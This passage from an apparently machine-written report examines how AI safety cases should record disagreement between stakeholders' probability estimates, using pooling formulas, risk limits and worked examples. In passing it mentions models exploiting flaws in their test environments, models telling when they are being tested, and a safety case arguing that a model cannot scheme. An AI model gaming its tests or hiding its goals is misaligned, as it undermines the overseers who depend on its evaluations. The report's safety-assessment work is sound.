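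Discussion doesn't reliably narrow disagreement between experts. In a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their scientific opponents, about 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent said it was complicated. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* also reports that scholars rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem.

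People's estimates do converge on simpler questions, but the group's average may not become more accurate. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as how many crimes Switzerland had recorded in a year. Students who saw each other's answers gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective error didn't shrink.

An identity about squared errors explains how this can happen. The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean estimate plus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the system in the shared-harm case really fails 5 percent of the time:

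| | Average squared error of the stakeholders | Squared error of their mean |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of 0.01 and 0.20 | 0.0121 | 0.0030 |
| Both move to 0.105 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

The stakeholders are now more accurate on average, but the linear pool is still 0.105 and the group still wrongly refuses the system. Stakeholder 1, who was closer to the truth, has moved further from it.

Exchanging reasons can improve a group's estimate if it gives some members information they lacked. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999 and found that it did better than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. But many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about specialists predicting an unprecedented disaster.

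## Whose probability does a safety case use now?

Even if experts never agree, somebody has to decide whether a plant may open or a system may run. In industries such as nuclear power, that person usually relies on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that firms had followed design rules without properly examining whether their systems were safe.

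Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each one for an advanced AI system:

- **Objective:** what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- **Argument:** the claims that together show that the system meets the objective. Here the main claim is that the system isn't capable enough to cause such an event.
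- **Evidence:** whatever supports those claims, such as test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave.
- **Scope:** the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system and with which safeguards. The developer needs a new case once the system has improved by more than a set margin.

The system counts as unsafe until the safety case shows otherwise. Normally the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer therefore makes the first estimate of the risk, and the reviewer and decision-maker respond to it.

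A safety case uses probability both to describe how safe a system is and to express confidence in that assessment, a distinction *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes. For example, an engineer might claim that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, and be 95 percent confident in the claim. The 1 in 100 describes the system, and a regulator can compare it with a limit. The 95 percent is the engineer's subjective probability that the claim is true, so the engineer expects to be wrong about one in 20 claims made with that confidence.

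### Who sets the limits?

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), building on work that followed a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the corresponding limit for American aircraft.

| Risk | Limit | Set by |
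|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker from the job | 1 in 1,000 per year | Health and Safety Executive |
| Death of a member of the public from a risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 per year | Health and Safety Executive |
| Death of either, if the risk is to be "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1 million per year | Health and Safety Executive |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year | Health and Safety Executive |
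| A failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | US Federal Aviation Administration |

A firm must reduce any risk between the "broadly acceptable" level and the upper limit as far as is reasonably practicable. So a plant that exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 annual risk of death may operate only if further precautions would cost far more than they are worth.

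The limit for accidents that kill 50 people is one point on an F-N curve, which shows how often accidents that kill at least N people may happen. Extending the curve to larger accidents requires a judgement about how much worse they are. The limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 per year if accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and 1 in 2 million per year if they must be a hundred times rarer. The figure of 1 in 10 million in the AI sketch is stricter than either, but Buhl and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

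Bloomfield and Rushby consider the choice of limit a social and political question, whose answer depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. For example, people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in the air. A public body can settle such questions openly, and people who dislike the answer can campaign to change it.

The firm produces the estimate that the regulator compares with the limit, and the regulator's specialists accept it or send it back. Neighbours who think an accident is 20 times more likely than the firm does can say so at a public inquiry, but their figure doesn't enter the calculation unless they persuade the regulator.

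### How confident is confident enough?

Testing is the simplest way to build confidence, and it shows how an assessor's starting beliefs affect the result. Suppose the two stakeholders in the shared-harm case watch a series of independent tests that resemble real use. Each is unsure of the true failure rate p. A common model of this uncertainty gives p a probability density proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1), which makes the starting estimate 1/(1 + b). Stakeholder 1 starts at 0.01, so b is 99, and stakeholder 2 starts at 0.20, so b is 4.

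If n tests all succeed, Bayes's rule adds n to b. A stakeholder's confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01 is then

1 − 0.99^(b + n)

| Tests without a failure | Stakeholder 1's confidence | Stakeholder 2's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 4% |
| 200 | 95% | 87% |
| 295 | 98% | 95% |

After the same 200 tests, a safety case by stakeholder 1 could report 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but one by stakeholder 2 could not. After another 95 successful tests, stakeholder 2 could report it too, so more testing can settle the disagreement at this failure rate. For a rate below 1 in 10 million, 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million tests without a failure, unless the assessor was already fairly confident at the start.

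The tests might also fail to resemble real use, or the argument might contain some other mistake. In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues worked out how much such doubts could matter in the worst case. If an assessor has confidence c that the failure probability is at most y, and knows nothing more, the probability of failure could be as high as

c × y + (1 − c) × 1

because the system might be certain to fail if the claim is wrong. With 95 percent confidence in a failure probability of at most 0.01, the result is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595. This is below the break-even probability of 0.091, so the stakeholders should use the system. With 90 percent confidence it is 0.109, and they should not. The decision changes at a confidence of about 92 percent, and few assessors could explain why they had written 95 instead of 90.

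This worst case is very pessimistic, since a system can be safe even if the argument for it is flawed. But it shows that an extremely low failure estimate means little without matching confidence. An assessor who was 99.9 percent sure that an AI system met the limit of 1 in 10 million would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the argument would give no information about the risk in that case.

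Some researchers have proposed formulas that combine an assessor's confidence in each claim into one figure for the whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually supported a method with an example where it happened to work, instead of testing it. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical risk scores can conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A reader can't tell from a final figure of 95 percent which parts came from tests and which from the assessor's opinion.

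Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording doubts as "defeaters", claims that anyone building or reviewing a safety case can attach to any part of its argument. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the team must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk, and can keep refuted ones on file for later reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a use for counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. These methods record dissent better than a single confidence figure does, though someone who raises a defeater needn't say how likely they think the harm is.

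### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI companies mostly don't state how much risk they would accept. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, they promised to say when a risk would become intolerable, and most did so with capability thresholds. A model crosses such a threshold when it can do something dangerous, and the company must then add safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

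The company judges what counts as sufficient. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.

Thresholds help when people disagree about the odds, because stakeholders who put the probability of harm at 0.01 and 0.20 can still agree on whether a model passed a test. But whoever chose the threshold had to decide that models below it were safe enough, and that decision depends on a view about probability, even if nobody writes it down.

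Ziosi and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. They review each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, for places where AI practice lacks scientific agreement, departs from established methods or fails to apply accepted ones. They point out that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, because the harm also depends on who has access to the model and what defences exist. The companies often leave out safety margins for errors in their tests, and rarely explain how they would combine separate risks into one decision.

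Another problem is that many companies measure "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the company's own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone, whereas each AI company largely sets its own limits. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to let panels of stakeholders or members of the public help set them.

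### Putting a number on the harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to make the companies' thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm. For each type of attack that an AI system might assist, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success:

expected harm = N × P × h

They then subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 10 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI system raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 percent, the expected harm would be $180 million, so the system would add $80 million. Someone who thought the success rate would rise to 20 percent would put the added harm at $200 million.

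The estimated harm also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues set exposure at 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and allow a higher value if anyone can download the model. They estimate that, for a model that can complete a full cyberattack by itself, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

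These results depend on many assumptions. The model starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the permitted exposure would fall from about 7.5 percent to 0.75 percent. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, while the model adds up harm over a year. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative success rates, attack volumes and exposure figures, which they say expert surveys, incident records and audits should eventually replace. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

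The minimum threshold for cyber risk that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches it once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which GPT-5.5 did in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the kind of interval they use, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run is still enough.

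The probabilities in the expected-harm model currently come from one team. The model still improves on a bare capability threshold, because critics can replace any number they dispute and see how the result changes.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for a model's release, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Nobody would accept this for an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, with testing as only one step. A case written at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document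 that confirms a decision already made.

They also criticise a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Leaving out the argument makes the case less rigorous, and it also means that a reader who rejects the conclusion can't tell which step to dispute.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about dissent. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that hearing both sides is a bad idea. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also come from safety engineering,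 support something similar.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, during a pause in training its most capable models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes it as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and investigating incidents. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended penalising models that exploit flaws in their test environments and keeping tamper-proof records of what models do. It also recommended tracking whether models can tell they are being tested, with thresholds for when to block further progress.

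OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought following them fully would be a great improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could give the companies common limits, though they would be creating it themselves.

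OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. This goes some way towards the continuous process that Feakins and colleagues want.

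OpenAI still bases its decisions on its own estimate. The company says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review those decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. It does not mention outside reviewers or any record of dissent when describing who decides.

### Bargaining over acceptable risk

A British government funding agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has put money into finding out how the public could have a say. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems against a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. In October 2024, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals, the agency offered £3.4 million for work on the social side of the programme. Among other things, it asked:

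- how representative groups could deliberate about safety requirements and acceptable levels of risk;
- which voting or bargaining methods could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals, preferences and tolerance for risk;
- how to find out what F-N curves a society would accept for AI.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams it chose. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads the team closest to this subject, which studies how to combine people's views on acceptable risk. Its members include Paul Goldberg, a co-author of the 2026 work on finding mixtures of options that everyone accepts. Aviv Ovadya's team works on public deliberation about AI requirements. The other four work on AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private data.

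ARIA planned for the projects to start in spring 2025 and last up to 18 months, ending by about autumn 2026. It expected to open a second call around then, with £1 million for evaluating the programme's effects on society.

ARIA's plan divides the work much as Pivato and Tchouante would. The public helps decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists build the model that estimates the probability of harm. But in the shared-harm case, the stakeholders already agree on how much risk is acceptable, since both would use the system if its probability of failure were below 1/11. They would have nothing to bargain over until someone asked whose probability of failure the model should use.

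## What must a safety case show when the estimates differ?

A safety case that gives a single figure for the risk already reflects a choice about whose probability counts. It could instead set out the disagreement, so that the decision-maker can see what depends on it. No theorem establishes what such a document should contain. The impossibility results, which Nakamura extended in 2025 to groups with more flexible beliefs, rule out any formula that counts everyone and respects all their shared preferences. But they also show where a hidden choice can change a decision, and each such choice suggests something a safety case should disclose. The six requirements below are this report's own derivation from those results, except where a precedent is named.

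### Separate the probabilities from the values

Suppose stakeholder 2 tells the developer only that using the system is worth −1.2. That value could reflect either a 0.20 probability of losing 10 or a 0.01 probability of losing 219, since 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−219) = −1.2. In the first case, more testing might persuade stakeholder 2. In the second, the two stakeholders already agree on the probability of harm, and the developer would do better to limit the damage. A safety case therefore needs each stakeholder's estimates of both the probability of harm and the size of the loss.

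A safety case also has to define the harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses the safety case of a firm called RobotCorp, which includes an argument from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined, and RobotCorp replaced the phrase with a numerical threshold. Without a threshold, two reviewers could give different probabilities just because they understood "severe" differently.

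Facts and values are not always easy to separate. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) treats the likelihood and severity of harm as the measurable side of risk, and whether the risk is acceptable as a social question. But it also calls risk a social construct, partly because nobody can fully quantify how people will use a system. A disputed assumption about users still belongs with the probability estimates, because records of actual use could show it to be wrong.

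### Report losses by state and by group

In the two-district case, each district expects a harm of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 by its own estimate, and a benefit of 0.95. The total harm is 0.90 and the total benefit is 1.90. A safety case that reported only these totals would show a net gain of 1, and the plant would pass, although one district is certain to lose 9. The calculation goes wrong because it multiplies each district's loss by that district's own probability. These two probabilities add up to only 0.10, although the leak is sure to reach one of the districts.

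Habli describes a form of argument in which the developer sets out the benefits and remaining risks for each affected group and argues that they are fairly distributed. *Ethics in conversation* reports a trial of this approach on Dora, an AI telemedicine system. The trial drew attention to risks to frontline clinicians, especially to their autonomy, that a study of patients alone could have missed.

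For the plant, though, the table needs a row for each state as well as a list of the groups. Each district expects 0.5, so the distribution looks perfectly equal until the table shows −9 and +1 in one row and +1 and −9 in the other. A real system may have thousands of states, but the developer can combine those in which the same people suffer similar losses.

### Record the estimate behind each approval

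*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which people vote on an amendment. Some want it to pass and others want it to fail, but each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. If someone proposes requiring a two-thirds majority, everyone supports the rule because each side expects to win under it, so a list of signatures would show complete agreement despite their conflicting beliefs.

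Each person who approves a risk should write down their estimate and the range of estimates at which they would still approve. North would approve the plant only if the probability of the leak reaching South were above 0.9, and South only if it were below 0.1. A reader can then see that no single estimate supports both approvals.

The record should include side payments too. If stakeholder 1 promises the indemnity of 7, stakeholder 2 approves the system while still estimating the probability of failure at 0.20. Without a record of that promise, the approval would look like a change of mind about the risk.

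People should make these entries before they see anyone else's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a safety case arguing that a model is incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The paper suggests that reviewers judge the remaining risk for themselves before reading the developer's assessment, to reduce bias. The same practice would suit stakeholders, because discussion can bring estimates together without making the group's average more accurate. They could revise their entries later, as long as the first ones stay on file.

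### Test the decision across the whole range

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* has an example that shows what is wrong with a developer choosing one honestly held estimate and leaving out the rest. A reform is worth 30 to each of two politicians in a good state and −70 in a bad one, so it is worth having only if the good state has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician puts this probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3.

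Neither politician can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet the common-taste Pareto condition would let the group adopt 0.8 as its only probability and pass the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's mirror principle, limited to people with common tastes, prevents this by requiring the group to keep at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6 in its range. At any such probability, the reform is worse than the status quo.

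A safety case should give the result at each stakeholder's estimate, and at both ends of any range a stakeholder gives. It should also state the break-even probability, so that readers who took no part in the process can compare it with their own estimates.

### Declare the weights and the pooling formula

If the group pools its estimates, the safety case should show what other reasonable choices would have given. This table shows what using the system is worth in the shared-harm case:

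| Stakeholder 2's belief weight | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | −0.78 | −0.28 |

The whole table shows that the decision about the system depends on how much the group trusts stakeholder 2 and on which formula it prefers. The middle figure in the last column, read alone, would suggest that the group had good grounds to use the system. The welfare weights make no difference here because the stakes are identical, but a safety case for the plant would have to show that the group refuses it at any weight for North between 0.1 and 0.9.

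Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people should decide democratically how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, for example through a council that takes expert advice. They fear that technical arguments could otherwise override the public's input. Their argument is convincing for welfare weights, but belief weights should still depend on evidence such as past accuracy. A council could reasonably choose how to judge that evidence.

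### Fix the rule for revising estimates in advance

In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies or analyses any risks. Likewise, before a test, each stakeholder should say how likely each result would be if the system were sound and if it were flawed. Otherwise stakeholder 2 could dismiss a pass by saying the test was too easy, and stakeholder 1 could dismiss a failure by saying the test was unfair.

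Two people can also start with the same estimate and revise it very differently after the same tests. Suppose every use of the system has the same unknown chance of failing. In the testing model used earlier, stakeholder 2 puts the chance that the next use fails at 1/(5 + n) after n successful tests, and would therefore accept the system after seven. Someone whose initial estimate, also 0.20, came from ten failures in 50 earlier uses might put it at 10/(50 + n), and would then need 61 successful tests.

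A group that uses linear pooling must also say whether it will pool before or after updating, since the order can change the result. The rule should revise only the probabilities. Under Critch's theorem, the welfare weights also shift towards the better forecaster, which would leave South with a twentieth of the total weight just after the leak reached it.

### A short safety case for the shared-harm system

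In the four-part format of Buhl and colleagues, a suitable objective for the shared-harm case is that each stakeholder should do better with the system than without it, whichever stakeholder's estimate they both use. The scope is a single decision that affects only these two people, with a gain of 1 if the system works and a loss of 10 if it fails. The break-even probability is 1/11, and the argument starts from these figures:

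| | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Value of using the system | 0.89 | −1.2 |
| Evidence that would change the decision | More than 9.9 times as likely if the system is flawed | More than 2.5 times as likely if the system is sound |
| Loss that would change the decision | Above 99 | Below 4 |

The system doesn't meet the objective yet. In the table, stakeholder 2 puts the odds of failure at 1 to 4, while the break-even odds are 1 to 10, so the developer could provide evidence that lowers stakeholder 2's odds by a factor of more than 10/4 = 2.5. Alternatively, the developer could limit the damage. If a failure causes a loss of L, the system's expected value to stakeholder 2 is 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × L, which is positive when L is below 4.

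The two remedies can also be combined. If the evidence is r times as likely when the system is sound as when it is not, stakeholder 2 accepts any loss below 4r. If a safeguard cut the loss from 10 to 6, the developer would need evidence only slightly more than 1.5 times as likely when the system is sound.

Suppose the developer has a test that a sound system passes 95 percent of the time and a flawed one passes 30 percent of the time. Either result would end the disagreement about what to do. A pass is about 3.2 times as likely if the system is sound, so it would lower stakeholder 2's estimate from 0.20 to 0.07, and both stakeholders would accept. A failure is 14 times as likely if the system is flawed, so it would raise stakeholder 1's estimate from 0.01 to 0.12, and both would refuse.

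The stakeholders can also agree before the test. If p is the probability that the system is flawed, a plan to run the test and use the system only if it passes is worth

(1 − p) × 0.95 × 1 + p × 0.30 × (−10) = 0.95 − 3.95p

The plan is worth 0.91 at stakeholder 1's estimate and 0.16 at stakeholder 2's. Using the system immediately is worth 0.89 to stakeholder 1, who therefore slightly prefers the plan if the test costs each of them less than about 0.02. Stakeholder 2 prefers the plan to having no system. Unlike the indemnity, the plan is good for both of them on either estimate, so it meets the objective without a bet or a pooling formula.

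The weakest claim in this argument is that a flawed system passes only 30 percent of the time. If it passed half the time, a sound system would be only 1.9 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, and stakeholder 2 would still refuse. The external review of Google DeepMind's case recommends that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the main claim, or at least which parts are weakest. In this case, the developer should identify the 30 percent figure as the weakest part and explain where it comes from.

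Test results in a real safety case may be less informative than they look. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes how Barrett and colleagues used confirmation theory, which measures how far evidence supports a claim, to assess the evidence for Google DeepMind's argument. According to this account, the test tasks gave only weak support to the stronger claims, such as the claim that the AI couldn't match the best humans at stealth in actual use. If a harmless system and a dangerous one would both probably pass, a pass does little to show which one the developer has built.

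### Four verdicts

With these disclosures, a decision-maker can sort proposals into four kinds:

| Verdict | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable on every estimate | Everyone gains, whichever person's estimate they all use | The system, with failure at 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Unacceptable on every estimate | The weighted total falls on every person's estimate, at all the declared welfare weights | The system, with failure at 0.12 and 0.20 |
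| Dependent on the pooling or weights | The answer changes with the estimate, the pooling formula or the welfare weights | The system, with failure at 0.01 and 0.20 |
| Approved for conflicting reasons | Everyone approves, but no single estimate would justify all the approvals | The two-district plant |

If a proposal is acceptable on every estimate, a decision-maker may approve it without choosing a formula for pooling the estimates. Checking the evidence behind the estimates is still worthwhile, because everyone may have relied on the same faulty report, or each person may have seen only part of the evidence and missed what it shows in combination. The approval should lapse if the system leaves the scope of the safety case.

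This verdict requires that everyone gains, because the total can rise even when someone suffers a serious loss. If the spared district's benefit is 11, the plant raises the districts' total by 2 wherever the leak goes. But on South's estimate, North's expected outcome is −8, so the case for the proposal depends on how the group weighs one district's gain against the other's loss. A decision-maker might still approve it, but would have to defend the weights.

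If a proposal is unacceptable on every estimate, the decision-maker should refuse it or send it back for redesign. Stakeholders who put the probability of failure at 0.12 and 0.20 need not settle which is right, because the system's expected value is negative on both estimates (−0.32 and −1.2). Arguing about the exact probability would waste time the developer could spend reducing the loss.

The belief-neutral criterion that Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong present in *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs* (2014) leaves cases of shared harm unranked. In slides from 2012, they still recommend the criterion for detecting trades that destroy value overall, for example when investors in a bubble build too much. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) identifies the incomplete ranking as a limitation and studies how a planner could select a belief instead.

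A regulator has to give the developer some answer. It can ask for more evidence, require a safeguard or permit a limited trial whose possible losses everyone accepts. If there is no time for any of these, it can apply the pooling formula and weights declared in the safety case. The regulator should then name that formula in its decision, along with the people whose estimates would have led to a different answer. Announcing that the safety case had shown the system to be safe would be misleading.

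The parties approve the plant for conflicting reasons, but at equal welfare weights it is unacceptable on every estimate. More generally, any agreement that fails the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues brings no gain in any state at some set of welfare weights. The decision-maker should check whether the declared weights are such a set.

The decision-maker should disregard such approvals and judge the proposal on its other merits. There may still be reasons to let people take a risk that falls only on themselves, as with the duellists, but the approvals are not evidence that the risk is small. This use of the no-betting test goes further than its inventors did. In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), Gilboa said the paper was meant only to give economists reasons to rethink their usual methods.

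### Can anyone measure the values?

Many people would struggle to say that a failure was exactly ten times as bad as a success was good. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) points out that even asking for probabilities is difficult. Analysts often use scoring rules, which reward experts according to how well their stated probabilities fit what happens. These rules usually assume that experts care only about their average reward, so in principle an analyst should also measure each expert's attitude to risk.

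For some purposes, the only question about values that stakeholders need to answer is at what probability of failure they would stop wanting the system. This is their break-even probability. Comparing it with people's estimates shows whether each stakeholder would approve the system under each estimate, without the common scale that the weighted totals need.

Rough values may also be good enough. Suppose the stakeholders can say only that the harm from a failure would be 5 to 20 times the benefit of a success. The break-even probability then lies between about 0.048 and 0.167. Stakeholder 1's estimate is below this range and stakeholder 2's is above it, so neither's decision depends on the exact ratio. The linear pool's 0.105 falls inside the range, so the safety case should say that the pooled result isn't reliable.

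### What if stakeholders misreport?

People who want the same outcome can still have a reason to lie about the odds. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a group that divides a fixed sum between two possible states and receives only the amount set aside for the state that occurs. The members all have the same interest in this money, and each knows what the others really believe. The group averages their reported probabilities and, given their shared attitude to risk, divides the money in the same proportions. Each member therefore wants the average to match their own belief.

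Suppose one member puts the probability of the first state at 0.01 and the other puts it at 0.20, as the stakeholders do with failure. The first reports 0 to pull the average down, and the second reports 0.40 to pull it up. The average is then 0.20, which is the second member's true estimate, and the first can't report less than 0. Chambers and colleagues show that with n people, the average settles at the median of their n true estimates and the n − 1 numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. When everyone's estimate is below 1/n, that median is the highest estimate.

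In larger groups, the individual reports become useless as evidence of what people believe. If 19 people put the probability at 0.01 and one puts it at 0.20, the honest average is about 0.02. If everyone reports strategically, the 19 report 0 and the one reports 1, which gives an average of 0.05. An outsider who saw these reports would wrongly conclude that everyone in the group was certain.

When an odd number of people must settle a single probability, using the median of their reports would remove the incentive to exaggerate, because someone above the median can't raise it by reporting an even higher number. But this doesn't solve the problem in general. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) proves that, among the rules it studies that resist exaggeration, only those that copy a single expert also satisfy a condition called certainty preservation.

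People can misreport their values too. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont about rules under which nobody can gain by lying about their beliefs or values. The theorem assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes and that the group picks any plan that is everyone's favourite. Such a rule must assign each possible state of the world to one person and choose that person's favourite outcome in that state. The group can therefore never choose an outcome that is everybody's second choice, however bad each person's favourite is for the others.

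Honesty may be the best policy under such a rule without being obviously so. A stricter standard requires even the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of lying, so that people don't need to predict what others will do. Panda and Pramanik prove that only a dictatorship meets this standard.

Another approach is to pay forecasters in a way that encourages honesty. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecaster says that rain is likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so may benefit from the rental. The mayor can remove the incentive to mislead her by paying the forecaster for accuracy, minus whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

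For stakeholder 2, this would mean paying 10 if the system failed and charging 1 if it worked, on top of the reward for accuracy. That amounts to full insurance, which is impossible if the harm is a death. Boutilier also shows that the mayor can't guarantee honesty unless she knows exactly what the forecaster stands to gain, though she can limit the incentive to lie. He assumes that everyone will eventually see whether it rained, but if a group refuses a system, nobody may ever learn whether it would have failed.

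A safety case can limit the damage from a false report, though it can't guarantee honest ones. A developer can't make a system acceptable on every estimate by understating the risk if someone else's recorded estimate is above the break-even probability. A critic who exaggerates the risk can turn an acceptable system into a disputed one, which causes delay, but must then defend the number. These protections fail if everyone involved has the same reason to understate the risk, so the safety case should include an estimate from someone with no stake in the decision.

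### Can one extreme estimate block everything?

If the range must include every estimate, a single person who puts failure at 0.99 could make any system look disputed. The safety case can list such an estimate together with what it would take to satisfy the person who holds it:

| Estimate of failure | Evidence needed in favour of a sound system | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | More than 1.1 to 1 | 9 |
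| 0.20 | More than 2.5 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.50 | More than 10 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | More than 90 to 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | More than 990 to 1 | 0.01 |

The table records extreme views without giving them a veto. It also shows when no realistic test or safeguard would change someone's mind. No evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the people preparing the safety case can reasonably ask anyone who gives one for a different number.

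Many extreme estimates also imply testable predictions. Someone who thinks the system will fail in half of all uses should expect ten successes in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. After ten successful tests that resembled real use, this person would need a good reason to keep that estimate. A more careful critic might predict that the system will work in tests but fail later, and should then be able to say what would cause the change.

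Reviewers could exclude estimates that nobody can defend, as the teams that study earthquake risks do. A developer might use this to exclude its critics, so the reviewers should be independent, apply the same standard to estimates of 0.99 and of one in a million, and publish their reasons. They should also give the verdict with and without the excluded estimates, so that the decision-maker can see whether the exclusion changes it. If it does, the exclusion deserves as much scrutiny as the tests.

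### Are the numbers too precise?

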